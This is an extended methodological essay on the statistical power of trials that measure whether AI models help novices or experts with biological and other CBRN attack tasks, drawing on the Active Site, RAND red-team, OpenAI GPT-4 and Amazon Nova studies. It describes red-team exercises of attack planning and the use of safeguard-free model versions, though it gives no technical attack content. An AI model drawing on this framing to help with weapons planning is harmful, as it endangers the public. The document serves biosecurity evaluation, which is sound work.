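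On a "typical" task of this kind, the model estimates that AI makes success 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model and its prior assumptions, there is a 95 per cent probability that the effect lies in that interval and an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all with such a task. For completing the three core tasks together, the model estimates a risk ratio of 1.32 and a 77.8 per cent probability of some benefit. The direct comparison gave a risk ratio of 0.79, meaning that the AI arm succeeded less often. The model's estimate is higher because it also uses data from tasks on which the AI arm did better.

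Pooling results across tasks makes sense only if help with one task is evidence of help with another, and the trial provides little evidence about whether it is. Hong and colleagues compared their pooled model with a version that estimated each task's effect separately, scoring both on how well they predicted data left out of the fit. The pooled model did only marginally better, scoring −309.0 against −310.8. The case for pooling therefore rests largely on a prior judgement that these laboratory tasks have something in common.

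The easy tasks also strongly influence the pooled figure. The warm-up and cell culture account for 217 of the 279 successes and, by a standard approximation, a little over half the information about how AI changes the odds of success. If AI helps more with routine work than with difficult work, the pooled figure will be too high for the tasks that matter most.

Participants also had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so the AI arm's lead in the first task gave more of its members a chance at the second. Among all participants, success at virus production was 1.54 times as common with AI. Among those who had passed cell culture, it was only 1.23 times as common, with 14 of 53 people succeeding with AI and 9 of 42 without it. The pooled estimate probably counts part of the cell-culture advantage twice.

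Hong and colleagues tried three other models and got broadly similar pooled estimates, although results for individual tasks varied. This makes it less likely that 1.42 is specific to one model. But all four models used the same five tasks, which the researchers had chosen. A "typical" task here means one that resembles those five, and a much harder step might not resemble them.

### Which large effects the trial made unlikely

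| What the estimate describes | Risk ratio | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completing all three core tasks, direct comparison | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 (confidence) |
| Completing all three core tasks, pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 (credible) |
| Success at a typical task, pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 (credible) |

Two of these intervals end at 2.62 by coincidence. The confidence interval is based on the nine people who completed the core tasks and requires no assumption about how the tasks are related. The credible interval describes success at a single hypothetical task and depends on the whole model. Both calculations use the same participants, so the shared limit is not independent confirmation. Active Site's summary of the trial puts the gain for an average novice between 0.69 and 2.4 times, which matches the pooled model's interval for the core tasks, not the registered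 comparison.

All three intervals make it unlikely that mid-2025 models raised novices' success threefold or more under these conditions. None excludes a doubling, or even the 2.15-fold gain that the planners assumed, so the trial could not rule out the ratio it was designed to detect.

The absolute difference is much clearer than the ratio. Success was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. The 21.6-point gain the planners assumed is far outside that range, as is the 15-point gain implied by the median forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected. When almost everyone fails in both arms, the difference in points must be small, even though the ratio remains very uncertain.

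The more useful measure is the one that would carry over to other settings. Even without AI, someone with a year to spend might succeed far more often than these novices did in eight weeks. If AI doubled that person's chances, the gain in percentage points could be much larger than any the trial could have shown.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

One common explanation for the low success rates is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that is hard to convey in text. Some of the trial's evidence fits this explanation. Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it increasingly believed that it would have helped them.

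Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found another cause in the participants' chat logs and notebooks. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio published their analysis, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, in November 2026 after joint work with RAND. It looked closely at one part of the DNA-assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set before starting the laboratory work. They could do this entirely on a computer, so a good model should have been able to help.

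Of the 77 people in the AI arm, 60 requested materials and 12 completed the task. The original coding counted 56 of the 60 as choosing correctly because the correct materials were among those they requested, but many of the 56 then used the wrong ones. This made it look as though 44 people had known what to use and then failed at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues re-coded the choice according to what each person used in the last recorded attempt. Of the 60, 27 had used the wrong materials, and another four had used the right materials with the wrong method. That left 29 people, rather than 56, who could have succeeded at the next stage.

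The success rate at the bench then rises from 21 per cent (12 of 56) to as much as 41 per cent (12 of 29). If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and succeeded at that higher rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI arm would have completed the task. That is 32 per cent, twice the actual figure. This is optimistic, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues likewise say nobody can know whether the others would have failed for another reason.

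The re-coding does not change the trial's result, in which 12 people in the AI arm completed the task, against 14 in the control arm. It does change the explanation, because bad advice from the models may have caused a good part of the failure that observers had attributed to poor manual skill. Hong and colleagues had already reported that models often suggested wrong sequences and materials for this task. The re-coding also casts some doubt on the count of 22 steps, one of which was requesting the correct materials.

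When almost everyone fails partly because of model errors, more people could succeed as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle poorly written questions much better than the 2025 models did. They conclude that future studies could find greater uplift. This is a prediction, because better model answers are not a measure of how many novices would now finish the task.

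### Repeating the trial with newer models

Active Site has committed to repeating the study, and METR proposes running such trials about every six months. A new one appears to be under way. The *Active Site* project page at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, mentions data expected from "a new 2026 novice uplift study", including chat logs and weekly notebook entries. Results do not appear to be public yet, and in November Rodriguez and colleagues still described studies with more advanced models as yet to come.

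The first trial measured the success rate of novices without AI, which planners of a repeat can now use. METR counts this among the trial's most useful results because experts had disagreed widely about that rate. The estimate is still imprecise, because five successes among 76 people give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.8 to 14.5 per cent. Detecting a doubling takes about 800 people per arm if the true rate is at the lower end of that range and about 120 if it is at the upper end.

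The choice of participants could push the success rate down further. In *Summer Humanities Fellow*, a job advertisement probably connected with the new study, Active Site seeks humanities graduates without direct laboratory experience to do biology projects with or without AI. In the 2025 trial, 88 per cent of participants had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. If only 3 per cent of the new participants succeeded without AI at tasks of similar difficulty, detecting a doubling would take about 750 people per arm. But if newer models enabled a third to succeed, a few dozen people per arm would be enough to detect the difference.

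## Noise, dropouts and contact between the groups

The sample sizes calculated so far assume that everyone in the AI arm uses the model, that nobody in the control arm does, that everyone stays to the end, and that no participant's result depends on another's. Few trials meet all these conditions. Each violation reduces a trial's power to that of a smaller trial, and a short formula usually gives the equivalent size. The worked examples below are calculations, not results from the cited works, and use the same power and significance level as before.

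### Differences between participants

A gain is harder to detect when scores are widely spread. In the invented trial used earlier, a gain of six marks with a standard deviation of 20 gave a *d* of 0.3, which takes 175 people per arm to detect. If the participants had been more alike and the standard deviation had been 10, the same gain would have given a *d* of 0.6, which takes 44 people per arm.

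Even beginners differ in ability. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues found that control participants who scored higher on nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 1.95, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.11 to 3.44).

Some people gain much more from a model than others, which adds further variation to the AI arm only. Suppose the average gain is six marks, and individual gains have a standard deviation of 15 and are unrelated to skill. The variance in the AI arm is then 20² + 15² = 625, so the standard deviation rises from 20 to 25 and the trial needs 224 people per arm instead of 175. The spread could instead narrow if AI helps the weakest participants most.

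The variance of pass-or-fail results, however, depends only on the success rate, so a wider range of skill doesn't increase it unless the rate changes too.

Researchers can reduce the spread in results by recruiting similar people. Some of the practitioners who spoke to Paskov and colleagues therefore favoured more carefully selected samples, even if that made them smaller or less representative. Others screened recruits for skill with AI or gave everyone introductory training. A trial restricted to skilled AI users would need fewer people to detect a given gain, but its result would apply only to such users.

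### Disagreement between graders

When experts mark written work, two of them may give the same plan different marks. This measurement error adds to the spread. If several graders mark each piece of work independently, the variance of the average mark is

σ²(work) + σ²(grader)/k

where σ²(work) is the variance from real differences in quality, σ²(grader) is the variance from grader error, and *k* is the number of graders. Averaging shrinks only the second term. However many experts mark the work, the participants still differ.

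The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how reliable a single grader is, defined here as the share of the variance in that grader's marks that comes from real differences in the work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends setting a minimum ICC and gives 0.70 as an example. The table shows how many people each arm needs to detect the six-mark gain if a single grader's marks have a standard deviation of 20.

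| Graders per piece of work | People per arm, ICC of 0.70 | People per arm, ICC of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | 175 |
| 2 | 149 | 131 |
| 4 | 136 | 110 |
| 8 | 129 | 99 |
| Unlimited | 123 | 88 |

Adding a second grader reduces the required sample more than adding another six after that. With an ICC of 0.70, even an unlimited number of graders would reduce the sample by only 30 per cent.

Readers can make this calculation for a published study only if they know how many people graded each piece of work and how closely the graders agreed. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for benchmark tests, asks developers to state both, and the same information would be useful for uplift studies.

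Averaging also does not remove errors that graders share. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can raise scores through superficial fluency or verbosity. If every grader overrates polished prose, the AI arm gets an undeserved advantage, and adding graders or participants will not remove it. Hiding who wrote the work may not help either, because graders still see the polished prose.

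### Non-use and contamination

Random assignment determines who may use the AI, but some people in the AI arm hardly touch it and some in the control arm find one anyway. Researchers call the latter contamination. Let *a* be the share of the AI arm that does not use the model and *b* the share of the control arm that does. If using AI raises a person's expected score by δ, the average gain is (1 − *a*)δ in the AI arm and *b*δ in the control arm. The measured difference is therefore

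(1 − a − b) × δ

If a fraction *a* of the AI arm ignore the model and a fraction *b* of the control arm obtain one, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so it rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *a* − *b*)². If *a* is 20 per cent and *b* is 5 per cent, the measured effect is 75 per cent of the true one, and the trial needs 1/0.75² ≈ 1.8 times as many people. Detecting a true *d* of 0.2 then requires 698 people per arm instead of 393.

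The formula treats use as all or nothing and assumes everyone would gain equally. Someone who consults a model in a quarter of the sessions may get only part of the benefit. If the people who ignore the AI are those it would have helped least, the loss is smaller than the formula implies.

Contamination is a greater danger in these studies than in many medical trials. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a patient in the control arm of a drug trial probably cannot get the drug, whereas participants in an uplift study can easily find a chatbot. Hong and colleagues limited the problem by having participants work on supplied laptops and banning outside study. In an exit survey, only four of the 76 control participants reported any AI use, in at most a quarter of sessions. Even if all four had received the full benefit, the measured effect would have shrunk by only about 5 per cent,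 but some participants may not have admitted to breaking the rules.

Non-use in the AI arm was harder to rule out. The trial counted participants as engaged with their assigned tools if they had made a single web search or model query, or attended one training event. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests a stricter definition of compliance, such as using the assigned AI for more than 80 per cent of tasks, verified by activity logs.

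Removing people who broke the rules does not fix the problem, although some practitioners suggested it to Paskov and colleagues. Control participants who seek out an AI may be the most determined ones, so removing them would leave a weaker control arm. The usual main analysis therefore compares everyone by assigned arm (intention to treat). Analysts can then divide the measured effect by (1 − *a* − *b*) to estimate the effect on people who followed their assignment, but this does not restore power, because it enlarges the standard error by the same factor as the effect.

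The purpose of the study determines whether participants who were offered a model but didn't use it should lower its estimated benefit. The intention-to-treat result estimates the effect of offering people a model, but an attacker who is determined to use one may gain more.

### AI inside search engines

An "internet only" control arm has become harder to define because search engines now often place an AI-written summary above their results. Control participants can therefore receive help from a language model without looking for it. The firewalls in the Active Site trial blocked these summaries too, but researchers have much less control over this when participants take part online from their own computers.

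If the summaries give everyone in the control arm half the benefit of the model under test, the measured effect is halved and the trial needs four times as many people to detect it. Blocking the summaries avoids this loss but makes the comparison less realistic, because a real attacker could read them.

There may be no neutral control condition. An expert told Paskov and colleagues that programmers already had autocomplete before AI coding assistants, so a study of an assistant measures a gain over some earlier technology. A trial that blocks all AI measures the total help a model provides, while one that allows AI summaries measures only what the model adds to tools people already have. That added help will usually be smaller and therefore harder to detect.

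### Dropouts

Dropouts reduce a trial's power even if they leave for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose AI raises success from 20 to 30 per cent, and 16 per cent of each arm drops out. If the analysis excludes them, the trial must enrol 347 people per arm instead of 291. If it counts them as failures, the success rates fall to 16.8 and 25.2 per cent, the gap narrows, and the trial must enrol 366 per arm.

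Excluding dropouts can also bias the result. In the invented trial with 50 people in each arm, 10 succeeded without AI and 15 with it. Suppose ten of the people who failed without AI had become discouraged and left, while everyone with AI stayed. Leaving out those ten would raise the control arm's success rate from 20 per cent to 25 per cent (10 out of 40) and cut the apparent gain from AI from 10 percentage points to 5. Counting them as failures preserves the original comparison, but the outcome then depends on persistence as well as skill.

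In the Active Site trial, 13 people in the AI arm and 12 in the control arm left early or missed too many sessions. The similar numbers are reassuring, although different kinds of people may have dropped out of each arm. Hong and colleagues offered a bonus for completing the study, which probably helped keep losses low.

### When teams are the unit

Participants in the AI arm can also pass on what the model suggested to control participants, who then benefit from AI without using it. These spillovers weaken the measured effect in the same way as contamination. Paskov and colleagues report that they are a particular risk in classrooms, laboratories and workplaces. Active Site kept its arms in separate rooms and blocked email and messaging.

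Another remedy is to assign whole classes or teams to an arm, so that people who talk to one another have the same tools. Some studies use teams because the task calls for several kinds of expertise. In both cases the team becomes the unit of assignment. Teammates' results tend to resemble each other, so a second person from the same team adds less information than one from another team.

The design effect measures this loss:

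1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The variance of an average over *n* independent people is σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance of individual results. When people work in teams of *m*, this variance is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Here ρ is again the intraclass correlation, this time the share of the variance in individual results that lies between teams. For teams of three with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, so a trial needs twice as many people for the same precision. For example, 36 people in 12 teams provide as much information as 18 people working alone.

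Working in teams does not reduce the effective sample size if ρ is 0, but if ρ is 1, the design effect is 3 and each team counts as one participant. A team also counts as one participant when it hands in a single joint piece of work, because there are no individual results to compare.

An analyst who treats teammates' results as independent will overstate the evidence. With a design effect of 2, the real standard error is about 1.4 times the calculated one, and a test designed to give false positives 5 per cent of the time will give them about 17 per cent of the time.

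These losses multiply. If a trial has 300 people in teams of three, a ρ of 0.5, and the 20 per cent non-use and 5 per cent contamination from the earlier example, it has roughly the power of a trial with 84 independent people who all follow their assignment. Its minimum detectable effect is a *d* of about 0.6, compared with 0.32 for a trial with 300 such people.

### RAND's 2024 red-team study

An experiment with models from the summer of 2023 shows how little a study with few teams can detect. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked researchers to play attackers and plan a biological attack. The researchers worked in 12 teams of three, called red cells. Each cell had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for one of four fictional scenarios. In every scenario, one cell had only the internet, while the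 other two each also had one of two unnamed language models. The study therefore compared eight plans written with AI to four written without it.

Four experts in biology and four in security rated how feasible each plan was on a scale from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational ratings into a viability score by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan with ratings of 5 and 1 scores 2.2, while one with two ratings of 3 scores 3.0, so a high rating in one area could not fully make up for a low rating in the other.

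The average score was 3.30 with AI and 3.52 without it, a difference of −0.22 points (*p* = 0.64). Cells with one model scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only cells and cells with the other scored 0.56 points lower, but neither difference was significant.

The report lists every plan's score, so readers can calculate what the study could have detected. The standard deviation was 0.995 among the eight plans with AI and 0.583 among the four without it. The standard error of the difference is √(0.995²/8 + 0.583²/4) = 0.457 points, which reproduces the published *p*-value. The 95 per cent confidence interval, allowing for the small number of cells, runs from about −1.25 to +0.80 points.

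By the same calculation, the minimum detectable effect was about 1.4 points, so AI would have had to raise the average plan's score from 3.5 to 4.9. On the study's scale, 3 means "significant flaws, requiring substantial revisions" and 5 means "several modest flaws", so this would have been a large improvement. Detecting a gain of half a point with 80 per cent power would have required about 80 cells, or 240 people.

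Mouton and colleagues put the detectable difference at about 1.0 point. That is roughly the smallest measured difference that would have been statistically significant, but the study would have missed a true gain of that size about half the time. They also write that a tenfold larger sample could detect a difference of 0.22 points. With the same spread of scores, that sample of 120 cells would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. An 80 per cent chance would require around 400 cells, or 1,200 people.

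If the 36 participants had worked alone and their plans had varied as much as the cells' plans did, the minimum detectable effect would have fallen to about 0.75 points. But each cell was supposed to combine a strategist with people experienced in biology and in language models. Individuals would have lacked that mix of skills, so their plans would have been a poorer guide to what an organised group could do.

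Much of the noise probably came from differences in who was on each team. Besides the 12 red cells, Mouton and colleagues gave AI to three other cells, all working on the same scenario. Two with little experience of biology or language models scored 1.25 and 2.12. The third, whose members were skilled with language models, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 cells. Its members appeared to succeed mainly because they read the scientific literature carefully, not because of the model. Walsh (2024) concluded in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that who is on a team probably matters more than whether it has a language model.

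The comparison with the best cell is not quite fair, because that cell started late and only four experts rated its plan, without the formal discussion held for the other plans. That discussion lowered the other plans' ratings by more than half a point on average, over twice the measured difference between the arms. Still, ratings varied enough among the 12 red cells alone to hide a modest effect, and extra graders would have helped little. Even if grader error accounted for a fifth of the variance, removing all of it would have lowered the minimum detectable effect only from 1.4 to about 1.3 points.

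Some cells may also have received little of the intended help. One model refused many detailed questions, and its users often went back to ordinary web searches, so the result is weaker evidence of how much the same model would help without its safeguards.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that "biological weapon attack planning is beyond the capability frontier" of the language models available in summer 2023. They acknowledged that the lack of a significant difference might reflect their small sample, and wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". The scores alone cannot support the conclusion about the capability frontier, because they are compatible with a gain of 0.8 points. The other evidence was that no plan, with or without AI, reached the satisfactory range, and that the chat logs contained no critical information that gave the AI cells a meaningful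 advantage over the internet. These findings are reasonable evidence against a large effect. But Mouton and colleagues note that a flawed study design or participants without the right expertise could have produced a null result even if the models were dangerous.

The finding has little bearing on current models. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which RAND has since published, argues that newer models do raise the risk and that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security.

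## Many outcomes and strict decision rules

The calculations so far assume that a study tests one outcome once. Many uplift studies grade the same work in several ways, include several tasks and groups of people, and test each result. Each extra test increases the chance of at least one false positive. Researchers can compensate by requiring stronger evidence from each test, but that makes real effects harder to detect. The worked examples are again calculations, and they assume 80 per cent power unless stated otherwise.

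### False positives and the Bonferroni correction

If AI has no effect and a study runs *m* independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the probability of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^m

If a model has no effect on any outcome and each outcome is tested independently at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is 23 per cent for five tests, 40 per cent for ten and 79 per cent for 30. Statisticians call this chance the family-wise error rate.

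The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten tests, the threshold for a significant *p*-value falls from 0.05 to 0.005. The probability of at least one false positive is never more than the sum of the probabilities for each test, so across all ten tests it is at most 5 per cent.

That guarantee holds however the outcomes are related, but the correction is stricter than necessary when they are closely related. For example, a participant who writes an accurate plan will often write a complete one too. If ten outcomes always agreed, the ten tests would amount to one, and the correction would needlessly reduce the chance of a false positive from 5 to 0.5 per cent.

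The table shows what the correction costs a study with 50 people per arm.

| Number of tests | Significance level for each | Minimum detectable *d* | Power to detect a *d* of 0.56 | People per arm needed to detect a *d* of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 80% | 50 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.73 | 50% | 85 |
| 30 | 0.0017 | 0.80 | 37% | 101 |

The first few extra tests increase the required sample the most. Going from one test to ten raises it by 70 per cent, while going from ten to 30 raises it by only about another 20 per cent.

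A study can avoid the correction by naming one primary outcome in advance. Under a European guideline on clinical trials, published by the Australian medicines regulator TGA (2024), multiple outcomes raise no concern if researchers define the primary variables beforehand and treat the rest only as supporting evidence. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a single primary outcome, or a composite score whose weights the researchers justify in advance. But it also recommends a stricter significance level of 0.005 for novel claims. That equals the Bonferroni level for ten tests, so a study that follows both recommendations loses as much power as one that corrects for ten outcomes.

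### When a missed danger costs more

Whether a correction is worthwhile depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed effect. Suppose researchers study 1,000 models with 50 people per arm and ten independent outcomes. One hundred of the models each raise scores on one outcome by a *d* of 0.5, and the other 900 have no effect. The researchers run one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from AI, and raise an alarm if any outcome is significant.

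Without a correction, they would raise false alarms about 361 of the harmless models and miss 12 of the dangerous ones. The correction would reduce the false alarms to 44 but increase the misses to 51. It would prevent about eight false alarms for each additional dangerous model missed, so it is worth using only if a miss is less than about eight times as bad as a false alarm.

A false alarm might delay a release or lead a developer to add unnecessary safeguards, but a follow-up study can expose the mistake. A missed danger may get no follow-up study, and the harm could be catastrophic. A ratio well above eight is therefore plausible for the most serious risks. However, a test that flags 40 per cent of harmless models would soon lose credibility, and developers might ignore it.

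Vaccaro and colleagues argue for leniency because strict corrections "can hide real risks". They want researchers to report both corrected and uncorrected *p*-values, along with effect sizes and confidence intervals. Readers who weigh false positives and false negatives differently can then reach their own conclusions.

### OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4

The dispute over an early OpenAI study was about this choice. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) reports an experiment with 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4.

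Participants worked alone, in sessions of up to five hours, on five written research tasks covering different stages of a biological attack. The tasks tested whether people could find and assemble information, not their ability to do laboratory work. Graders scored each answer out of ten for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which answers came from the AI arm. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

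| Average gain with GPT-4 (points) | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

Experts used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while students used the standard version. The experts' larger gain may therefore be due to their model as well as their training. The gain in completeness may partly reflect writing habits. OpenAI notes that language models produce long answers, whereas people searching the internet do not always write down everything they find.

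OpenAI ran a one-sided test for each of five measures on each of five tasks in each of two cohorts, making 50 tests. None was significant after a Bonferroni correction, although OpenAI does not report how many tests it corrected for. If it corrected for all 50, each *p*-value had to be below 0.001. With 25 people per arm, the minimum detectable *d* would then have been about 1.1, compared with 0.7 for a single test. The power to detect a true *d* of 0.5 on any one measure would have fallen from 55 to 9 per cent.

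OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 "provides at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, and that this uplift was too small to be conclusive. It acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects, and wrote that the unrestricted model may help experts find information about biological threats. It also warned that missing a danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm in this kind of study. In a footnote, OpenAI added that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that and made no correction.

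### Marcus's objection and the case for the correction

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, called the footnote "extremely dubious". He argued that the Bonferroni correction is meant for studies in which researchers try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one works. In his view, this study had an obvious hypothesis, that GPT-4 makes people more accurate, so the right analysis was one uncorrected test of total accuracy. He thought OpenAI had, probably by accident, understated a real risk by using the correction. According to Walsh, other critics also objected mainly to the correction.

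*Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that a correction is necessary for conclusions about a whole set of hypotheses, but not for conclusions about individual hypotheses. By this reasoning, OpenAI needed a correction to claim that GPT-4 improved at least one of the 50 results, but not to claim that it improved total accuracy.

The argument for keeping the correction is that OpenAI listed five measures without naming one as primary. If it had found nothing in accuracy but a large gain in completeness, critics could have called completeness the obvious test. The FDA, the American drug regulator, says in draft guidance reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that analyses devised after a trial has failed can suggest hypotheses but "do not yield definitive results", because a desire for success may influence the choice of analysis. But a developer that tests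 its own model for danger has the opposite incentive, since a null result makes the model easier to release, and the correction does nothing to prevent bias towards a null result.

The number of tests only partly explains why total accuracy did better. Averaging five tasks also cancels some of the noise in each. If scores on different tasks had a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of a person's average would be 60 per cent of that for a single task, so the same gain in points would give a *d* about 1.7 times as large. A researcher who favours corrections could still have tested the average instead of each task, which would have meant ten tests across five measures and two cohorts, and a significance level of 0.005. The footnote gives no *p*-value, so readers cannot tell whether total accuracy would have met that threshold.

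Two of Marcus's supporting arguments are weaker. He noted that more experts reached a score of eight with GPT-4 than without it on all five tasks, and compared this to five coin tosses all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so a few unusually able people in the AI arm could have raised the count on every task. If the differences on the five tasks had a correlation of 0.5, all five would favour AI by chance about one time in six. He also noted that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with one of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, random assignment would put at least four of those five people in the AI arm about 17 per cent of the time.

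Marcus's objection to reading the result as reassurance holds with or without the correction. OpenAI did not say whether the footnote referred to experts, students or everyone. If it referred to the experts, and their gain of 0.88 points was only just significant, the 95 per cent confidence interval would extend to about 1.9 points. "At most a mild uplift" therefore describes the measured gain better than the largest gain the data allow. Marcus called for a follow-up with more experts and one preregistered test without a correction, a design that would have avoided the dispute.

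OpenAI later took a more precautionary position. Fortune (2025) reported that the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk level for biology under its safety framework. In a post about preparing for such models, OpenAI wrote that it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before choosing safeguards.

### The Amazon Nova study

A much larger study, published in July 2026, shows that a strict decision rule can cancel out much of the statistical power gained by adding participants. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unnamed pre-release model at Amazon. They report that 527 people with limited relevant training wrote plans for a fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack.

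Each domain had three groups of 35 to 49 people. The first group wrote plans with only internet access and revised them with the model on a second day. The second also wrote plans with only internet access but did not return. The third had the model from the start. Gupta and colleagues could therefore compare the third group's plans with the first-day plans of the other two (the plan-from-scratch comparison), and the first group's revised plans with its originals (the plan-revision comparison).

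Two technical and two operational experts marked each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. If their scores differed widely, further experts joined them. The experts rated each stage of a plan for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, and also rated the plan as a whole. In biology, this gives up to 29 measures for each comparison, with five for each of five stages and four for the whole plan.

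Gupta and colleagues reported "material uplift" in a domain if at least one measure met all of these conditions:

- The gain was significant at the 5 per cent level after a Bonferroni correction.
- The gain was at least 10 per cent of the measure's range, or one point on an 11-point scale.
- The gain met both requirements in the plan-from-scratch comparison and in the plan-revision comparison.

The model exceeded the thresholds only in the radiological domain. In the chemical domain, operational scores improved when people revised their plans with the model, but technical scores did not. The biological and nuclear domains showed no material uplift. After further safety training and changes to its content filters, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds on a retest.

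The published counts do not quite agree. The group sizes add up to 531 people, not 527. The paper gives the number of expert graders as 67, but lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, which makes 78. The second discrepancy may arise because the radiological and nuclear technical experts "largely coincided". If all 11 radiological experts also graded nuclear plans, the total would be 67. Neither discrepancy would change the power calculations much.

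### What the biology comparison could detect

In biology, 49 people wrote plans with the model from the start and 90 wrote them without it. The minimum detectable effect for two arms of unequal size is

2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With 49 and 90 people, this gives a *d* of 0.50 before any correction. Gupta and colleagues do not give the number by which they divided the significance level. If it was 29, the minimum detectable *d* rises to about 0.71. The power to detect a true *d* of 0.5 falls from 80 to about 38 per cent, and the power to detect a *d* of 0.2 falls from 20 to about 2 per cent. (These figures assume roughly normal scores. The rank-based test that the study used would have slightly less power with such scores.)

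The minimum gain of 10 per cent also causes studies to miss real effects, because a measured gain falls below the true gain about half the time. If a model improved plans by exactly 10 per cent of the scale, it would fail this condition in about half of all studies, however many participants they had. A rule meant to catch every gain of one point must either set its threshold below one point or depend on whether the confidence interval includes a gain of that size.

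### Requiring two comparisons to succeed

If two independent tests each have 80 per cent power, the probability that both succeed is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. A study that requires both to succeed therefore misses more than a third of the effects it was designed to detect. Each test needs about 89 per cent power to raise the joint power to 80 per cent, which requires 31 per cent more participants.

The same trade-off arises when a drug must improve two outcomes to win approval. The FDA explains that this requirement reduces the chance of wrongly declaring a drug effective, but makes it easier to miss a real benefit unless researchers adjust for it. A regulator has good reason to accept that trade-off, because approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects without helping them, but in a safety study the missed effect is the danger the study was meant to detect.

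Amazon's two comparisons are not fully independent, because both use the first group's original plans. If those plans happened to be unusually good, both measured gains would be too small. If a person's first-day and second-day scores have a correlation of 0.5, the two measured gains in biology would have a correlation of about 0.2. Two tests with 80 per cent power would then both succeed about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent if they were independent.

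Meeting all the conditions together is much harder. Suppose biology scores had a standard deviation of two points, so a one-point gain was a *d* of 0.5. A model that truly produced this gain in both comparisons would pass the first about 38 per cent of the time, the second about 50 per cent, and both about 20 per cent.

That figure is for a single measure, but a domain needed only one successful measure out of up to 29, so a model that improved many aspects of a plan would have more chances to pass. How much this helps depends on how closely the measures are related. If good plans score well on everything, the extra measures add few real chances, but each one still makes the corrected threshold stricter.

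Gupta and colleagues defend the joint rule because it gives confidence that a gain is a real improvement and not noise. The rule provides much of that protection even without a Bonferroni correction. If neither the model nor a second day of work had any effect, at most about 5 per cent of biology studies would falsely show a gain on the same measure in both comparisons at the ordinary 5 per cent level, even with 29 measures. Adding the correction makes such false alarms extremely rare but considerably reduces power.

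On the second day, no group revised its plans without the model. People had four more hours to work on plans they already knew, and might have improved them anyway. An improvement in the plan-revision comparison is therefore weak evidence that the model helped. The comparison between separate groups provides stronger evidence.

The joint rule also does not fit the threat very well. Someone who can write a much better plan from scratch with a model is more dangerous even if the model does not help them revise an existing one. Gupta and colleagues found that the two comparisons could diverge, with significant changes in opposite directions in at least one domain. They conclude that measuring only one type of uplift could mislead, which is a good reason to report both but not to require that a danger appear in both.

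### The meaning of "no material uplift"

The biology finding means that no measure met every condition. This is reasonable evidence against a very large gain across both comparisons. But even if the average plan-from-scratch scores had been identical with and without the model, the 95 per cent confidence interval would have extended to a *d* of 0.35 in either direction. A gain of that size would move a person from the 50th to the 64th percentile of people without the model.

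The label also covers very different results. A domain would receive it if it showed no difference at all, a large gain in only one comparison, or a gain of 9 per cent of the scale in both. The chemical result came close to the threshold in one comparison but received the same label as the biological result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that reports of uplift experiments make clear what the experiments do and do not have the power to detect. For this study, that would mean giving confidence intervals for both comparisons and stating the minimum detectable effect of the whole rule, not just of one test.

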